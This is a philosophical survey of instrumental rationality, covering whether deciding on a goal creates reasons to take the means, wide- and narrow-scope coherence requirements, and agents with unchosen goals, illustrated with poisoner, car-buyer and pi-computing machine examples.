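Cheng-Guajardo is willing to accept that a decision creates a reason even when the goal is bad, but denies that people ought to take the means to whatever they intend. Other reasons can outweigh this one without cancelling it. A reason is cancelled when it no longer exists, as when your friend releases you from a promise. But what makes murder wrong usually has nothing to do with what makes decisions create reasons. So if the poisoner's decision creates a reason, the wrongness of the murder outweighs that reason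 but doesn't cancel it. It sounds odd to say that someone like Caligula or Iago had a reason for what he did, but Cheng-Guajardo, like Schroeder in the case of the president's headache, thinks this is because the remark would be beside the point in most conversations.

Cheng-Guajardo also argues that we do not need a separate requirement to be coherent. Suppose two people each intend a goal that they ought to pursue, but only one intends the means. The other can't fix this by giving up the goal, because she ought to pursue it. She ought to take the means, and her failure to do so fully explains what is wrong. If she ought not to pursue the goal, her mistake is having it at all. Goals that are neither required nor forbidden, such as taking the left can, are the hard cases for this argument, and a reason that comes from the decision itself would help with them.

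As with Raz's flower, we can test for such reasons by removing whatever might outweigh them. Suppose that White could rotate his tiles by pressing a button, with no downside for anybody. If his decision to rotate them created even a weak reason to press the button, we should notice it here, but he still seems to have no reason to press it. He would be inconsistent if he kept the intention and didn't press the button, but he could resolve this just as well by giving up the intention.

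Rippon also objects that very weak reasons don't seem to explain how irrational it is to fail to take the means. Rippon calls people "clever" if they take the means to goals they have no good reason to pursue, and "obtuse" if they have such goals but don't take the means. Clever people can seem just as rational, in one way, as people with good goals, which is hard to explain if they are merely responding to reasons too weak to matter in practice. Nobody seems badly irrational for ignoring a very weak reason, but a poisoner who is set on murder and never buys the poison does.

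According to Cheng-Guajardo, Raz's early work held that deciding to do something gives a person both a reason to do it and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Raz's later work mainly discusses exclusionary reasons. These could explain White's walk to the museum. If his decision gives him a reason to set aside the attractions of visiting Gilly, only the reasons for going south are left. But exclusionary reasons need limits too, because it would be no better for the poisoner's decision to create a reason to ignore the case against murder than to create a reason to buy poison.

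### Chang on commitment

Ruth Chang distinguishes given reasons, which do not depend on the agent's will, from reasons that people create by committing themselves to something. In her view, people can create reasons only when the given reasons fail to settle what to do.

Chang thinks this happens in many cases besides exact ties. A career in law and a career in philosophy may each be better in some ways, with neither better overall. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law would make law the better choice. Often it would not, which suggests that the careers were never equal. Chang calls such options "on a par". Someone who commits herself to philosophy can then have more reason to be a philosopher than a lawyer, and so more reason to apply to graduate school.

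This deals with the poisoner, because the given reasons already settle that he should not commit the murder, and no commitment can change that. It also avoids most of White's theoretical argument, because a commitment has an effect only when the given reasons already permit the goal, so it cannot make a goal worth adopting if it wasn't before. The penny is still a difficulty if the cans are otherwise identical, but Chang can say that the given reasons then favour the cheaper can and leave no room for a commitment.

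Chang's view says little about ordinary decisions, which is its weakness here. Committing to a career involves much more than settling on a can of beans, and most people would settle on the beans without putting their will behind the choice. But a shopper who has settled on the left can and reaches for the right one still seems to be making a mistake. So even if Chang is right that commitments can create reasons, something else must explain why it makes sense to take the means to an adopted goal in everyday cases.

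### Whether a decision matters because it makes success likelier

Kolodny agrees with Brunero that decisions matter because they help to predict what people will do. The agent's own intentions can affect the probability that the means will help, and so the strength of the reason under General Transmission. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of drying laundry outside. The laundry is more likely to dry if the weather is fine, the children are not playing with the hose, and the person hanging it out does not intend to water the garden at the same time. On this view, the intention matters in the same way as the weather, by affecting how likely the laundry is to dry.

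In White's case, suppose that the exhibition and the visit are each worth 10, and that he has decided on the museum. Because of that decision, he has a 0.9 chance of seeing the exhibition if he walks south, but only a 0.1 chance of seeing Gilly if he walks north. He then has a reason of strength 9 to walk south and a reason of strength 1 to walk north, which explains why walking north would be a mistake. This also avoids the simplest kind of bootstrapping, because deciding to do something worthless creates no reason to take the means when the probability is multiplied by a value of zero.

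White objects that decisions would still affect how strong reasons are. Suppose visiting Gilly would be twice as good as seeing the exhibition, and the probabilities are the same as before.

| What he has decided | Reason to walk south to the museum | Reason to walk north to Gilly |
|---|---|---|
| See the exhibition | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.1 × 20 = 2 |
| Visit Gilly | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 |

If he has chosen the worse option, he has much more reason to take the first step towards it than towards the better one. On these figures, the visit would have to be more than nine times as good as the exhibition before he had more reason to walk north. White thinks that someone who doubts whether there is enough reason to take the means should have the same doubts about the goal, and that stubbornly sticking to the goal should not be enough to resolve those doubts.

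White does not deny that intentions help to predict behaviour, but he objects to people using such predictions to decide whether they have enough reason to take the means to a goal they themselves intend. His objection seems right as long as the decision is open to revision. Gilly, wondering whether to stay in, can reasonably treat White's decision as a fact about how the afternoon will go. White himself could go to her house if he changed his mind, so he should not treat his own stubbornness as something outside his control. But if he has no time to think again, or knows that he would not change his mind, the low probability that he will go to her house is a good reason not to set off north. The predictive view is therefore more plausible for agents that cannot reconsider.

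### Reasons to act for the sake of a goal

White thinks all these views mistakenly assume that a reason to take the means is a reason to perform an action that one could equally well perform for some other purpose. He proposes instead that if you have a reason to pursue a goal, and an action is necessary for achieving it, you have a reason to perform that action in order to achieve that goal. The pleasure of Gilly's company gives him a reason to walk north in order to see her, but not to walk north in order to see the exhibition, which is what he would be trying to do if he set off north after deciding on the museum.

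White thinks it does not follow that he has a reason to walk north, just as having a meeting at nine does not give someone a reason to get to the office before noon. Arriving at five to nine is a way of arriving before noon, but so is arriving at eleven, which is not what the meeting gave them reason to do. Similarly, suppose you cannot both join an important protest and visit your sick mother in hospital. This could justify skipping the protest to be with her, but not skipping it to watch repeats of *Seinfeld*.

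White extends the principle to means that are not necessary. You might have reason to thank a friend, and you could do so by taking her to dinner or sending a card. Booking a table is neither necessary nor sufficient for thanking her, but it is a necessary part of the dinner. So you have a reason to book a table in order to thank her by taking her to dinner. Like Kolodny, White excludes superfluous steps.

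This account explains why White's decision matters without making it a reason. On this account, which follows Bratman, an intention sets a problem for further deliberation. Once White has settled on the museum, the question is which way to walk to get there, and he has no reason to walk north for that purpose. If he reopens the decision, he has as much reason as ever to walk north in order to see Gilly. If there is no reason for the murder, deciding on it gives the poisoner no reason to buy the drug in order to commit it.

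Judith Jarvis Thomson's example of a dying patient suggests an objection. The patient is in great pain that only a lethal dose of a drug would relieve, and wants the dose. Thomson thought it absurd that whether the doctor may give the drug should depend on whether she secretly wanted revenge. It may seem equally absurd that a vengeful doctor has no reason to give it. White answers that even this doctor has a reason to give the drug in order to relieve the pain. If she gives it out of revenge, she has not done what she had reason to do. This reply is consistent, but it means giving up the plain answer that the patient's pain is a reason to give the drug, whatever the doctor's purpose.

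### Korsgaard on willing a goal

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asked why people are required to take the means to their goals. She argued that rationalists cannot explain how this requirement motivates people and that empiricists cannot explain how it guides them. In her view, the requirement depends on the agent's autonomy, or capacity to govern itself.

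Korsgaard's objection to the empiricists depends on the difference between irrationality and error. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) describes someone who mistakes white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives to it. This person is wrong about what is in the glass, but the action makes sense given what they believe. Some philosophers think every apparent failure to take the means either involves a mistake like this or shows that the person did not really want the goal. If so, nobody could knowingly violate the requirement to take the means to their goals. Korsgaard argued that the requirement would then merely describe how certain beliefs affect people, and could not be a rule about what they ought to do.

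Willing a goal must therefore involve something that people can fail to live up to. Korsgaard thinks that it involves a commitment, in which one prescribes to oneself both the goal and the means it requires. Willing the goal requires making this commitment but not keeping it, so someone can will a goal and still fail to take the means. On this account, Julia has broken no commitment by staying at home, because she wants to climb Everest but has not willed it.

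Such a commitment may not create a reason. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, notes that Broome read Korsgaard as claiming that intending something is a reason to do it. Wallace thinks she is instead describing how the choice looks to the person making it, who accepts a principle about what one has reason to do. On this reading, a poisoner who wills the murder must think he has a reason to get the drug, but he could be wrong. Korsgaard also thinks that making any choice commits a person to obeying the moral law, so the poisoner's commitments would conflict. In her essay, she argues that we could be required to take the means to our goals only if some goals were themselves required.

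Korsgaard comes closer to bootstrapping when she discusses a "heroic existentialist", who chooses a goal without supposing that there is anything good about it. She thinks even this person must regard the choice as creating a reason, because otherwise he would have nothing to say to himself when tempted to give up. Wallace replies that the existentialist could tell himself that this is what he has resolved to do, and carry on without believing that his resolution justifies anything. More generally, Wallace thinks people can commit themselves to goals they do not endorse.

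Korsgaard also considers what would happen to someone who never took the means. If timidity, idleness or depression always stopped me from pursuing my goals, my conduct would depend on whichever desire or impulse was strongest at the time. My will would be no different from these impulses, so Korsgaard concludes that "I, considered as an agent, do not exist". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the reply that this gives me no reason to take the means on any single occasion. One failure threatens my existence as an agent only if there are enough others. Similarly, someone who never practises the piano will not remain a pianist for long, but that does not show that a pianist who practises every day must practise tonight.

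The reply succeeds against the argument from constant failure. Korsgaard could appeal instead to commitment, since even one failure to take the means breaks a commitment. But she would need to explain why breaking a commitment is always contrary to reason, even when the goal is pointless or wicked.

### Which agents can adopt a goal

These views count different things as adopting a goal, so they cover different agents. The predictive view requires the least, because anything that makes the later steps more likely has the same effect as an intention. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, knowing that someone will coerce you into doing something can matter in the same way as intending to do it. The predictive view therefore covers a machine that computes pi, even if it recalculates its best action at every moment and never settles on a plan. If there is some reason to compute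 more digits, the machine has a reason to buy processors that it will probably use. White's principle also covers the machine if it can buy processors for the sake of computing digits, whether or not it chose that goal.

The tie-breaking view requires an intention, but the intention can come from anywhere. Builders could therefore give a machine a tie-breaking reason by installing an intention, but not by installing a goal that the machine pursued without settling on anything. On Cheng-Guajardo's view, the reason comes from deciding, so a goal that the builders installed would presumably not create one.

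Chang requires a commitment, which the builders cannot make on the machine's behalf. But a machine that never chose its final goal might still commit itself to particular means. Suppose there is reason to compute more digits and that two suppliers offer processors that are on a par. If the machine could commit itself to one supplier, then on Chang's view that commitment could create a reason to buy from that supplier. Korsgaard requires the machine to prescribe the goal to itself, so it would not be enough for the machine to keep a record of which actions lead to more digits and act on it.

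## Is an agent that keeps its goal but refuses the means merely incoherent?

Raz imagines questioning a woman who has decided to buy a car. She knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Perhaps her decision gave her a reason to make an offer, and she is ignoring it. But then a poisoner's decision to poison someone would also give him a reason to buy poison. Many philosophers therefore think the fault lies in how her intentions and beliefs fit together. They have to specify which combinations are faulty, and they disagree about whether she has any reason to avoid them.

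### The conditions of instrumental coherence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent is instrumentally incoherent at a particular time if all of the following are true at that time:

- It intends to achieve a goal.
- It believes that it will achieve the goal only if it intends, now, to take a certain means.
- It does not intend to take that means.

Refusing a means is incoherent only if the agent believes the means is necessary, since someone who refuses to fly to Alaska may be planning to sail. The agent must also believe that she has to intend the means, not only that it has to happen. Suppose a dentist intends to remove a tooth and believes that she can't do so without causing pain. She need not intend to cause pain, because the pain will come whether she intends it or not. But she does need to intend to use her instruments, since she won't use them by accident.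 Similarly, a machine that can't compute pi without heating the room can coherently compute pi without intending to heat the room.

The word "now" is there because people can often leave decisions about the means until later. A student beginning a doctorate may know that she will eventually have to submit some final paperwork, but she doesn't need to intend to submit it yet, as long as she trusts herself to form the intention when the time comes. In Raz's example, he decided two weeks ago to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight. The visit is two hours away, the journey takes an hour at most, and he hasn't yet thought about whether to walk or take the underground, a bus or a taxi. He might also intend to retire to the seaside in 20 years and drop the idea after 10. Even if he never formed an intention about the means, he would not have been irrational.

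Raz also describes a smoker who wants to quit. Several gradual plans have failed, and the smoker now believes the only way to succeed is to stop altogether. He is still working up the nerve, and Raz thinks the smoker is not yet irrational. The definition gives the same result if the smoker believes he could still succeed by deciding next week. If he believed he would never quit unless he decided today, the definition would make him incoherent, which seems right. But people seldom believe they must decide now or fail, so instrumental incoherence in this strict sense may be rare.

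Another difficulty is that people can believe something without being certain of it. Suppose you believe that you will arrive on time only if you steal your neighbour's car, which you refuse to do, but you think there is a very small chance that you could make it by bicycle. It may still be reasonable to try cycling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that you can reasonably have the goal of arriving on time, but not the intention. The definition doesn't apply to an agent that only estimates probabilities if the agent has no settled intentions, or never simply believes that a means is necessary.

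The definition also leaves out means that are merely helpful, but which means are necessary depends on exactly what the agent intends. A machine that intends to compute a trillion digits of pi by Friday may need extra processors. If it intends to compute as many digits as it possibly can, almost anything that would add to the total is necessary. Michael Smith and Ralph Wedgwood think that a theory of instrumental rationality should also cover desires and non-necessary means. Such a theory would need a way to weigh how much a means helps against its drawbacks, which the standard definition does not need.

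### Wide and narrow scope

*A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* presents the poisoner's case as a short argument. Suppose you stand to inherit your aunt's fortune. If you want to poison her, you ought to use cyanide. You do want to poison her. Therefore, you ought to give her cyanide. The conclusion follows from the premises but is plainly false, so the first premise must connect what you want with what you ought to do in the wrong way.

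The requirement to be coherent causes the same trouble if we state it carelessly. There are two ways to state it:

- **Narrow scope:** if you intend to kill your aunt and believe that you will do so only if you intend to use cyanide, then rationality requires you to intend to use cyanide.
- **Wide scope:** rationality requires that, if you intend to kill your aunt and believe that you will do so only if you intend to use cyanide, you intend to use cyanide.

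The two sentences differ in what "requires" covers. In the narrow-scope version, it covers only the intention to use cyanide, so anyone who has the goal and the belief must form that intention. If people ought to do what rationality requires, then the poisoner ought to form it. In the wide-scope version, "requires" covers the whole combination, so nothing follows about the intention to use cyanide on its own.

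Rippon compares this to a mistake about necessity. It is necessarily true that if the cat is on the mat, something is on the mat. But even if the cat is on the mat, it is not necessarily true that something is on the mat, because the cat could have been elsewhere. In the same way, the poisoner could have had a different goal.

Thomas Hill defended a wide-scope version in 1973, as did Stephen Darwall in 1983. Broome (1999), in *Normative requirements*, argued more generally that such requirements, rather than reasons, govern correct reasoning, and Wallace followed this approach. Broome thought beliefs work the same way. If you believe something that entails a conclusion, it doesn't follow that you ought to believe the conclusion, because your original belief may be false. Raz points out that every claim entails itself, so if believing something gave you a reason to believe whatever it entails,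 every belief would justify itself.

The wide-scope requirement leaves the poisoner three ways to become coherent:

| | Intends the killing | Believes it requires intending to use cyanide | Intends to use cyanide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherent poisoner | Yes | Yes | No |
| Takes the means | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives up the goal | No | Yes | No |
| Revises the belief | Yes | No | No |

These changes are not equally good. Only giving up the murder also corrects the moral wrong. Revising the belief makes sense if he learns that another poison would work, but it would be wishful thinking if he were just nervous about handling cyanide. Defenders of the wide-scope version can say that wishful thinking breaks a separate rule about following the evidence, and that murder is wrong for reasons unrelated to coherence. But then the requirement to be coherent doesn't determine which change he should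 make. It also relies on his being able to give up the murder.

### Whether a reason to take the means comes back

Raz objects that the wide-scope version does not escape bootstrapping, the creation of reasons merely by adopting a goal. Suppose the poisoner has a reason to be coherent. If we hold his belief fixed, he can become coherent either by giving up the murder or by getting the cyanide. Raz thinks that people have reason to do whatever would make them conform to the reasons they have. So the poisoner has a reason to give up the murder and a reason to get the cyanide, although he has no reason to do both. Given other considerations, he clearly ought to give up the murder. But he would still have some reason to get the cyanide, only because he intended to kill someone.

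Raz's argument assumes that a reason to do one thing or another is a reason to do each of them. Rippon thinks this is a logical mistake that comes from misunderstanding what people normally mean when they say that someone has a reason to do this or that. Raz allows exceptions. If you have to do either A or B only because you have a reason to do A, you may have no reason to do B. But this exception doesn't help the wide-scope view, because the supposed reason to be coherent is not a reason for any particular way of becoming coherent.

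A better reply draws on Kiesewetter and Gertken's view that a reason to take some means to a goal need not be a reason to take each possible means. If they are right, the poisoner could have a reason to become coherent but no reason to get the cyanide, because giving up the murder would be a much better way to become coherent. The same reply works for pointless goals, since someone who has decided to rotate his bathroom tiles can become coherent at least as easily by dropping the plan.

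### Is there any reason to be coherent?

Even if the wide-scope version avoids bootstrapping, people may have no reason to satisfy it. A club's rules can require members to wear ties without giving anyone a good reason to wear one. Broome originally thought that people ought to be coherent but later gave up this view. In *Is rationality normative?* (2007), he found no satisfactory argument that rational requirements give people reasons. He rejected the suggestion that being rational helps people achieve what they ought to achieve, and the suggestion that rationality consists in responding correctly to reasons. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* treats Raz's objections to instrumental rationality as special cases of the broader worries about coherence that Kolodny explored.

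A reason to be coherent is hard to find, partly because it would have to apply on every occasion. There may be a reason to have a general disposition to be coherent, but that would not give the car buyer a reason to be coherent today. It isn't even clear that the disposition helps people do what they ought, because they can become coherent by giving up a good goal as well as by taking the means to it. A reason to be coherent would also have to apply to beliefs and intentions together, but evidence that a belief is true supports the belief, while an intention is supported by what acting on it would achieve or respect.

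Jonathan Way suggests that the reason to be coherent comes from wasted effort. Intending to do something uses psychological resources, since people keep track of their progress and stay ready to take the means. If the car buyer is never going to make an offer, she is wasting these resources. This waste occurs whenever someone has a goal and doesn't intend the means they need, so it could explain why there is a reason to be coherent on each occasion.

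But incoherence can also save effort, as Raz pointed out in criticising Wallace. People who intend something impossible often waste a lot of work on it. Someone who doesn't intend to take the means avoids this; the car buyer, for example, doesn't negotiate with the seller. Way can reply that she is still wasting attention. That seems true, but the waste may be trivial, and in the poisoner's case it may be welcome, because it leaves him less attention for other crimes. A small waste of attention that other considerations can easily outweigh does not explain why the poisoner seems so irrational.

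Bratman thinks people have a reason to be coherent because they have a reason to govern themselves, and coherence is part of self-governance. Anyone who is incoherent therefore fails to govern themselves on that occasion, even if they are coherent the rest of the time. This makes his argument stronger than the similar argument that constant incoherence would destroy a person's agency, which does not apply to a single lapse.

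The main difficulty is whether self-governance has any value when the goal is terrible. Raz argues that a capacity can be valuable even though some uses of it have no value. The ability to drive or play chess is valuable, for example, but people don't have a reason to do these things whenever they can. He thinks being rational about the means to a murder likewise has no value. Bratman could reply that the poisoner would govern himself equally well by giving up the murder, so we can value self-governance without valuing an efficient murder.

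This reply still would not explain why coherence seems to be a requirement. If becoming incoherent for a minute would somehow save a life, the reason to save the life would outweigh the reason to govern oneself. A person who did this would act well but still be incoherent. Broome's wide-scope requirement is strict, meaning that an incoherent person always violates it, and a reason that can be outweighed cannot account for this. One response, which Fogal favours, is that rationality exerts pressure on people's attitudes rather than imposing strict requirements.

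Alex Worsnip proposes that people have reason to treat some combinations as off-limits when they deliberate. For the car buyer, these include intending to buy the car without ever intending to make an offer. He thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate this way, whether or not it brings a benefit such as saving effort. He therefore doesn't have to find a benefit in every case, but his view is unlikely to persuade someone who doubts that coherence matters.

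### Kolodny's transparency account

Kolodny denies that there is a reason to be coherent as such, and tries to explain why there seems to be one. His explanation relies on the idea that an incoherent person always has some attitude, or combination of attitudes, that they ought to change. Suppose the car buyer does not intend to make an offer, and has good evidence that she won't get the car unless she does. She then has good evidence that she won't get it, so there is no point in intending to buy it, and the intention has some downside. Having neither intention would be better than her present combination, though having both may be best of all.

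If she notices that she is incoherent, she can infer that there is some change she ought to make, so she ought to think about which one. If she concludes that she has decisive reason to make an offer, then telling her that rationality requires one only points out what she already thinks she has reason to do. Kolodny calls this the Transparency Account. The requirement seems to her to have authority because the reasons she believes she has would have authority if she had them. But she could be wrong about those reasons, and perhaps she ought to forget about the car. Kolodny therefore concludes that the requirement's authority is only apparent.

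The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Kolodny's account with the case of a woman who intends to kill her boss and knows that she ought to give up this intention. Instead, she forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is necessary for the killing. This goes against her own judgement about what she has reason to do, so on Kolodny's account she has met no requirement by forming this intention. But she seems to have become more rational in one respect, because she now intends the means to her goal. Bridges also argues, in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, that the Transparency Account fails to explain why rationality appears to give people reasons.

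Kolodny could answer that the coffee poisoner has merely become more effective, and that we mistake effectiveness for satisfying a requirement. This answer is plausible for a machine that computes pi. If the machine keeps a record of what produces digits but has no beliefs about what it has reason to do, nothing would make coherence seem authoritative to it. We could still say it was bad at computing pi if it failed to buy processors it needed. Kolodny's answer is less plausible for the coffee poisoner, who might herself think it absurd to remain set on the killing and do nothing to the coffee.

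### Whether the fault lies in the agent's beliefs

Kieran Setiya and Wallace, whose views philosophers call cognitivist, trace the fault to the agent's beliefs. Setiya holds that people who intend to do something believe that they will do it. The car buyer therefore believes that she will buy the car, and she also believes that she will buy it only if she intends to make an offer. These beliefs entail that she intends to make an offer, so logic requires her to believe that too or give up one of them. But she could believe that she intends to make an offer and be wrong, so Setiya also has to explain why this mistake about her own mind would be irrational. Wallace makes the weaker assumption that people who intend to do something believe that it is possible. On his view, the car buyer has three beliefs that cannot all be true: that she can buy the car, that she can't buy it unless she intends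 to make an offer, and that she does not intend to make one.

This approach would make instrumental incoherence a familiar kind of inconsistency, but people can intend things that they don't believe they will do. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows that he tends to go on autopilot once he is riding. He would still be incoherent if he believed that he would get there only by intending to take a different road, but didn't intend to take it. Setiya's account can't explain this, because the cyclist has no belief that he will succeed. Wallace's account can, because the cyclist believes that stopping is possible. Richard Holton argues that people can even intend what they do not regard as a live possibility, drawing on Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who is certain that he will break down under torture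 but is determined not to.

Raz doubts that contradictory beliefs explain what is wrong with incoherent people, even if such people always have them. A contradiction shows that at least one of the beliefs is false, but most people already know that some of their beliefs are false. It doesn't show which one is false, and giving them all up could mean losing several true beliefs. In the ancient paradox of the heap, for example, plausible claims about how many grains of sand make a heap lead to a contradiction. People can reasonably go on believing these claims until they find out which one is wrong. If Raz is right, cognitivists still have to explain why it matters whether the car buyer's beliefs are consistent.

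### Raz on capacities that work badly

Raz's own explanation is that the car buyer's ability to respond to what she sees as reasons is not working properly. Wallace (2005), in *Comment on Raz*, says that Raz believes in virtues of agency, dispositions and patterns of thought that generally help people achieve what they set out to do. Even one failure to take the means shows that such a disposition has failed.

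Raz calls instrumental rationality a myth because he thinks no special standard applies to means. The failings that stop people from pursuing their goals also cause trouble elsewhere. For example, someone who constantly dithers may miss the chance to buy the car she has decided on, and may also never decide to do things she knows she should.

Mark Schroeder objects that this view still implies that people have a reason to take the means to their goals. If the capacity to be rational is valuable, he argues, it seems bad to be irrational on any occasion, so people have a reason to do what avoids irrationality. Raz rejects every step. In his example, John intends to get milk for his baby and knows that he must go to the shop. John would be irrational not to go, but his reason for going is that the baby needs milk, and it would be odd for him to go in order to avoid irrationality.

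Failing to take the means is sometimes a sign of good judgement. Nomy Arpaly points out that people may hold back because they unconsciously realise that they ought not to go ahead. A poisoner who keeps putting off buying the cyanide may be responding to the reasons against murder without realising it. Raz accepts this, and says such a person may already have given up the goal without being fully aware of it, in which case he is not irrational. But if he can neither give up the murder nor pursue it, Raz thinks he is irrational, however much we sympathise with him.

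The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Raz's standards only evaluate people. Someone can learn that their hearing is poor without feeling that they ought to do anything about it. But people who notice that they are incoherent feel pressure to change their minds, and when we advise incoherent people, we tell them they need to change something. Raz can explain much of this pressure by saying that people usually believe their goals are worth pursuing. Once the car buyer notices that she has neglected the means, what she sees as her reasons for buying the car will also seem to be reasons for making an offer. Like Kolodny's similar explanation, this one has trouble with people who pursue goals they think are worthless or wrong.

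Brunero describes a fault that does not depend on what the agent thinks of its goal. An intention succeeds if the agent carries it out, and a belief succeeds if it is true. The car buyer believes that she will get the car only if she intends to make an offer. As long as she does not intend to make one, either this belief is false or her intention to buy the car will fail. The same would be true of the coffee poisoner, and of a machine that intended to compute more digits of pi but did not intend to buy the processors it believed it needed. This explains what is wrong with each combination of attitudes, but it does not follow that any of these agents has a reason to take the means.

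## What changes when the agent did not choose its goal, or cannot give it up?

The poisoner can meet the wide-scope requirement either by intending to get the cyanide or by deciding not to kill anyone. An agent that cannot give up its goal doesn't have the second option. And if reasons to take the means come from the agent's own decision or commitment, it is unclear whether an agent has them when somebody else supplied the goal.

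### Three senses of "unchosen"

Calling a goal unchosen can mean that the agent did not decide to adopt it, does not endorse it, or cannot give it up. Endorsing a goal means judging it worth pursuing. These features often occur separately. A violinist whose parents started her on the instrument when she was four might never have decided to become a musician, but think it is worth being one and be able to stop tomorrow. A smoker might have chosen to start at 20, but now think the habit is stupid and be unable to stop intending to smoke.

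On a value-based theory, it makes no direct difference whether the agent chose the goal or can give it up. If music is worth playing, the violinist has reason to buy new strings, no matter who first had the idea of playing it. The same is true on a simple desire-based theory, so a smoker who craves cigarettes has some reason to buy them even if he wishes he didn't crave them.

If deciding creates reasons, as Cheng-Guajardo thinks, it matters where the goal came from. On that view, the parents' decision gave the violinist no reason to practise, although her own later decision to carry on could have. On Korsgaard's view, it matters whether the agent endorses the goal, because she thinks that willing a goal means prescribing it to oneself. Endorsement also matters to Raz's explanation of why neglecting the means is irrational, because he thinks people normally believe their goals are worth having.

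Whether an agent can give up a goal matters to the wide-scope requirement, and also if decisions count only because they help predict what people will do, as Kolodny and Brunero hold. If there is any reason to smoke, a smoker who is sure to keep intending to smoke has more reason to buy a lighter than one who may quit tonight, because he is more likely to use it.

### A man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn's *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993) describes a goal that its owner sees no good in. Quinn imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, but not in order to hear music, news or anything else. He could not see how this state would give him any reason to turn on a radio, even if he would lose nothing by doing so. The state might help explain why he does it, but it would not make doing it sensible.

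This is a problem for anyone who thinks that desires give people reasons and that a desire is just a disposition to act in certain ways. On that view, Quinn's man wants to turn on radios and so has a reason to do it. He also seems able to take means to his goal. In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add that he will enter a room because he believes there are radios inside, but not if he believes they are wired to explosives. If he has no reason to turn on the radios, on a transmission theory he has no reason to enter the room either.

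Quinn concluded that being disposed to pursue something cannot by itself justify pursuing it. The person must also think that doing so would bring something good or avoid something bad. This favours a value-based theory, or at least the view that people must believe their goals are good.

Smithies and Weiss defend desires as a source of reasons. They agree that the man has no reason to turn on radios, but they think this is because he doesn't want to. In their view, to desire something is to be disposed to feel attracted to it, or to feel averse to going without it. The man has neither disposition, so he has no desire, and his case cannot show that desires fail to give reasons.

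Smithies and Weiss support this with the principle that someone has a reason to do something only if it would be rational for them to believe, on reflection, that they have one. If the man asked himself why he keeps turning on radios, he would find that he doesn't enjoy it and that it benefits nobody. He could learn of his disposition only by watching his own behaviour, and the fact that he keeps turning on radios does not count in favour of doing it. Someone who felt drawn to turning on radios could notice the feeling, and Smithies and Weiss think the feeling would count in favour of doing it.

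They accept that this makes some odd reasons possible. In an example from Donald Davidson, a man has a yen to drink a can of paint. They think his yen gives him a reason to drink it, although he has a much stronger reason not to, because it would make him ill. But they do not think every urge gives a reason, since you can feel an irresistible urge to vomit without feeling at all positive about vomiting.

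A desire-based theorist could instead say that the man does have a reason to turn on radios, but one too weak to mention, as Schroeder says about the president who could cure a headache with a missile. This reply is less convincing here because Quinn supposed that turning on the radio has no downside. Nothing would outweigh or obscure a weak reason, yet the man still seems to have none.

The reply from Smithies and Weiss is better, but it makes reasons of this kind depend on conscious feeling. They accept that a creature without feelings could have states that moved it to act just as our feelings move us. Such a creature would have no more reason to pursue its goals than Quinn's man has to turn on radios. The same would be true of a pi machine that felt nothing about digits. If its builders could make it feel attracted to digits, on this view it would have some reason to compute them and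 to buy processors, even though it would not have chosen the feeling.

Quinn's example does not depend on where the man's goal came from. If he had taken a pill knowing it would put him in this state, he would still have no reason to turn on the radios. The violinist got her love of music from her parents, and it gives her at least as good a reason to turn on a concert as if she had acquired it on her own.

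Even without a reason, he would be incoherent if he intended to turn on the radio across the room and believed he had to get up to do so, but did not intend to get up.

### Wantons and other animals

Quinn's man could ask himself whether turning on radios is worth doing. Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), described agents who never ask such questions. He compared two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict also has a desire not to take the drug, and he wants to act on that desire. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt called such an agent a wanton, and thought all non-human animals and very young children are wantons.

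Frankfurt's test concerns which desires people want to act on, which is not quite the same as what they judge to be worth pursuing. But his examples show that someone can be good at finding the means to a goal without endorsing it. Frankfurt pointed out that wantons, who don't care which of their desires they act on, may be able to reason very well about how to get what they want. A wanton addict could plan a burglary in detail to pay for the drug. The unwilling addict could plan the same burglary just as well, although he does not want to act on his desire for the drug.

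Korsgaard drew a similar line between people and other animals in *Morality and the Distinctiveness of Human Action* (2006). In her view, an animal's goals come from its instincts, emotions and learned desires. Suppose a male wants to mate with a female but also wants to avoid fighting a larger male who is approaching. The strength of his feelings determines what he does. He may act cleverly, and the action is still his own. But he can't ask whether wanting to mate is a good reason to risk a fight. Korsgaard thinks people can ask whether any of their desires is a good reason to act.

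On her account, an agent can act for a goal without prescribing that goal to itself. If the requirement to take the means comes from such a prescription, an animal that neglects the means has not broken a commitment, because it never made one. We can say only that it pursued its goal badly. The same would be true of a machine that pursued digits of pi with great skill but could not ask whether they were worth computing.

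### Goals that people pursue against their own judgement

People can decide that a goal isn't worth pursuing and pursue it anyway. Philosophers call this akrasia, or weakness of will. It is a problem for Korsgaard if she is right that choosing a goal means accepting a principle about what one has reason to do.

Wallace thinks people can show a form of instrumental rationality, which he calls cleverness, in pursuing goals they don't think they should pursue. He imagines resolving, in a spiteful mood, to burn a roommate's books without believing that this is good or justified in any way. He carries them out to the back yard and throws them on the fire. In a milder case, he goes out for a bottle of rum while thinking that he really shouldn't, and keeps going even though the first shop is closed and the second has sold out. People who put off worthwhile but difficult work often show the same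 ingenuity in finding other things to do.

People can pursue such goals cleverly, so they can also pursue them badly. Suppose the book burner knows that he can't start a fire unless he finds some matches. He still intends to burn the books, but he doesn't intend to look for matches. He is making the same mistake as someone who intends to buy a car and never makes an offer, even though he doesn't think anything counts in favor of burning the books.

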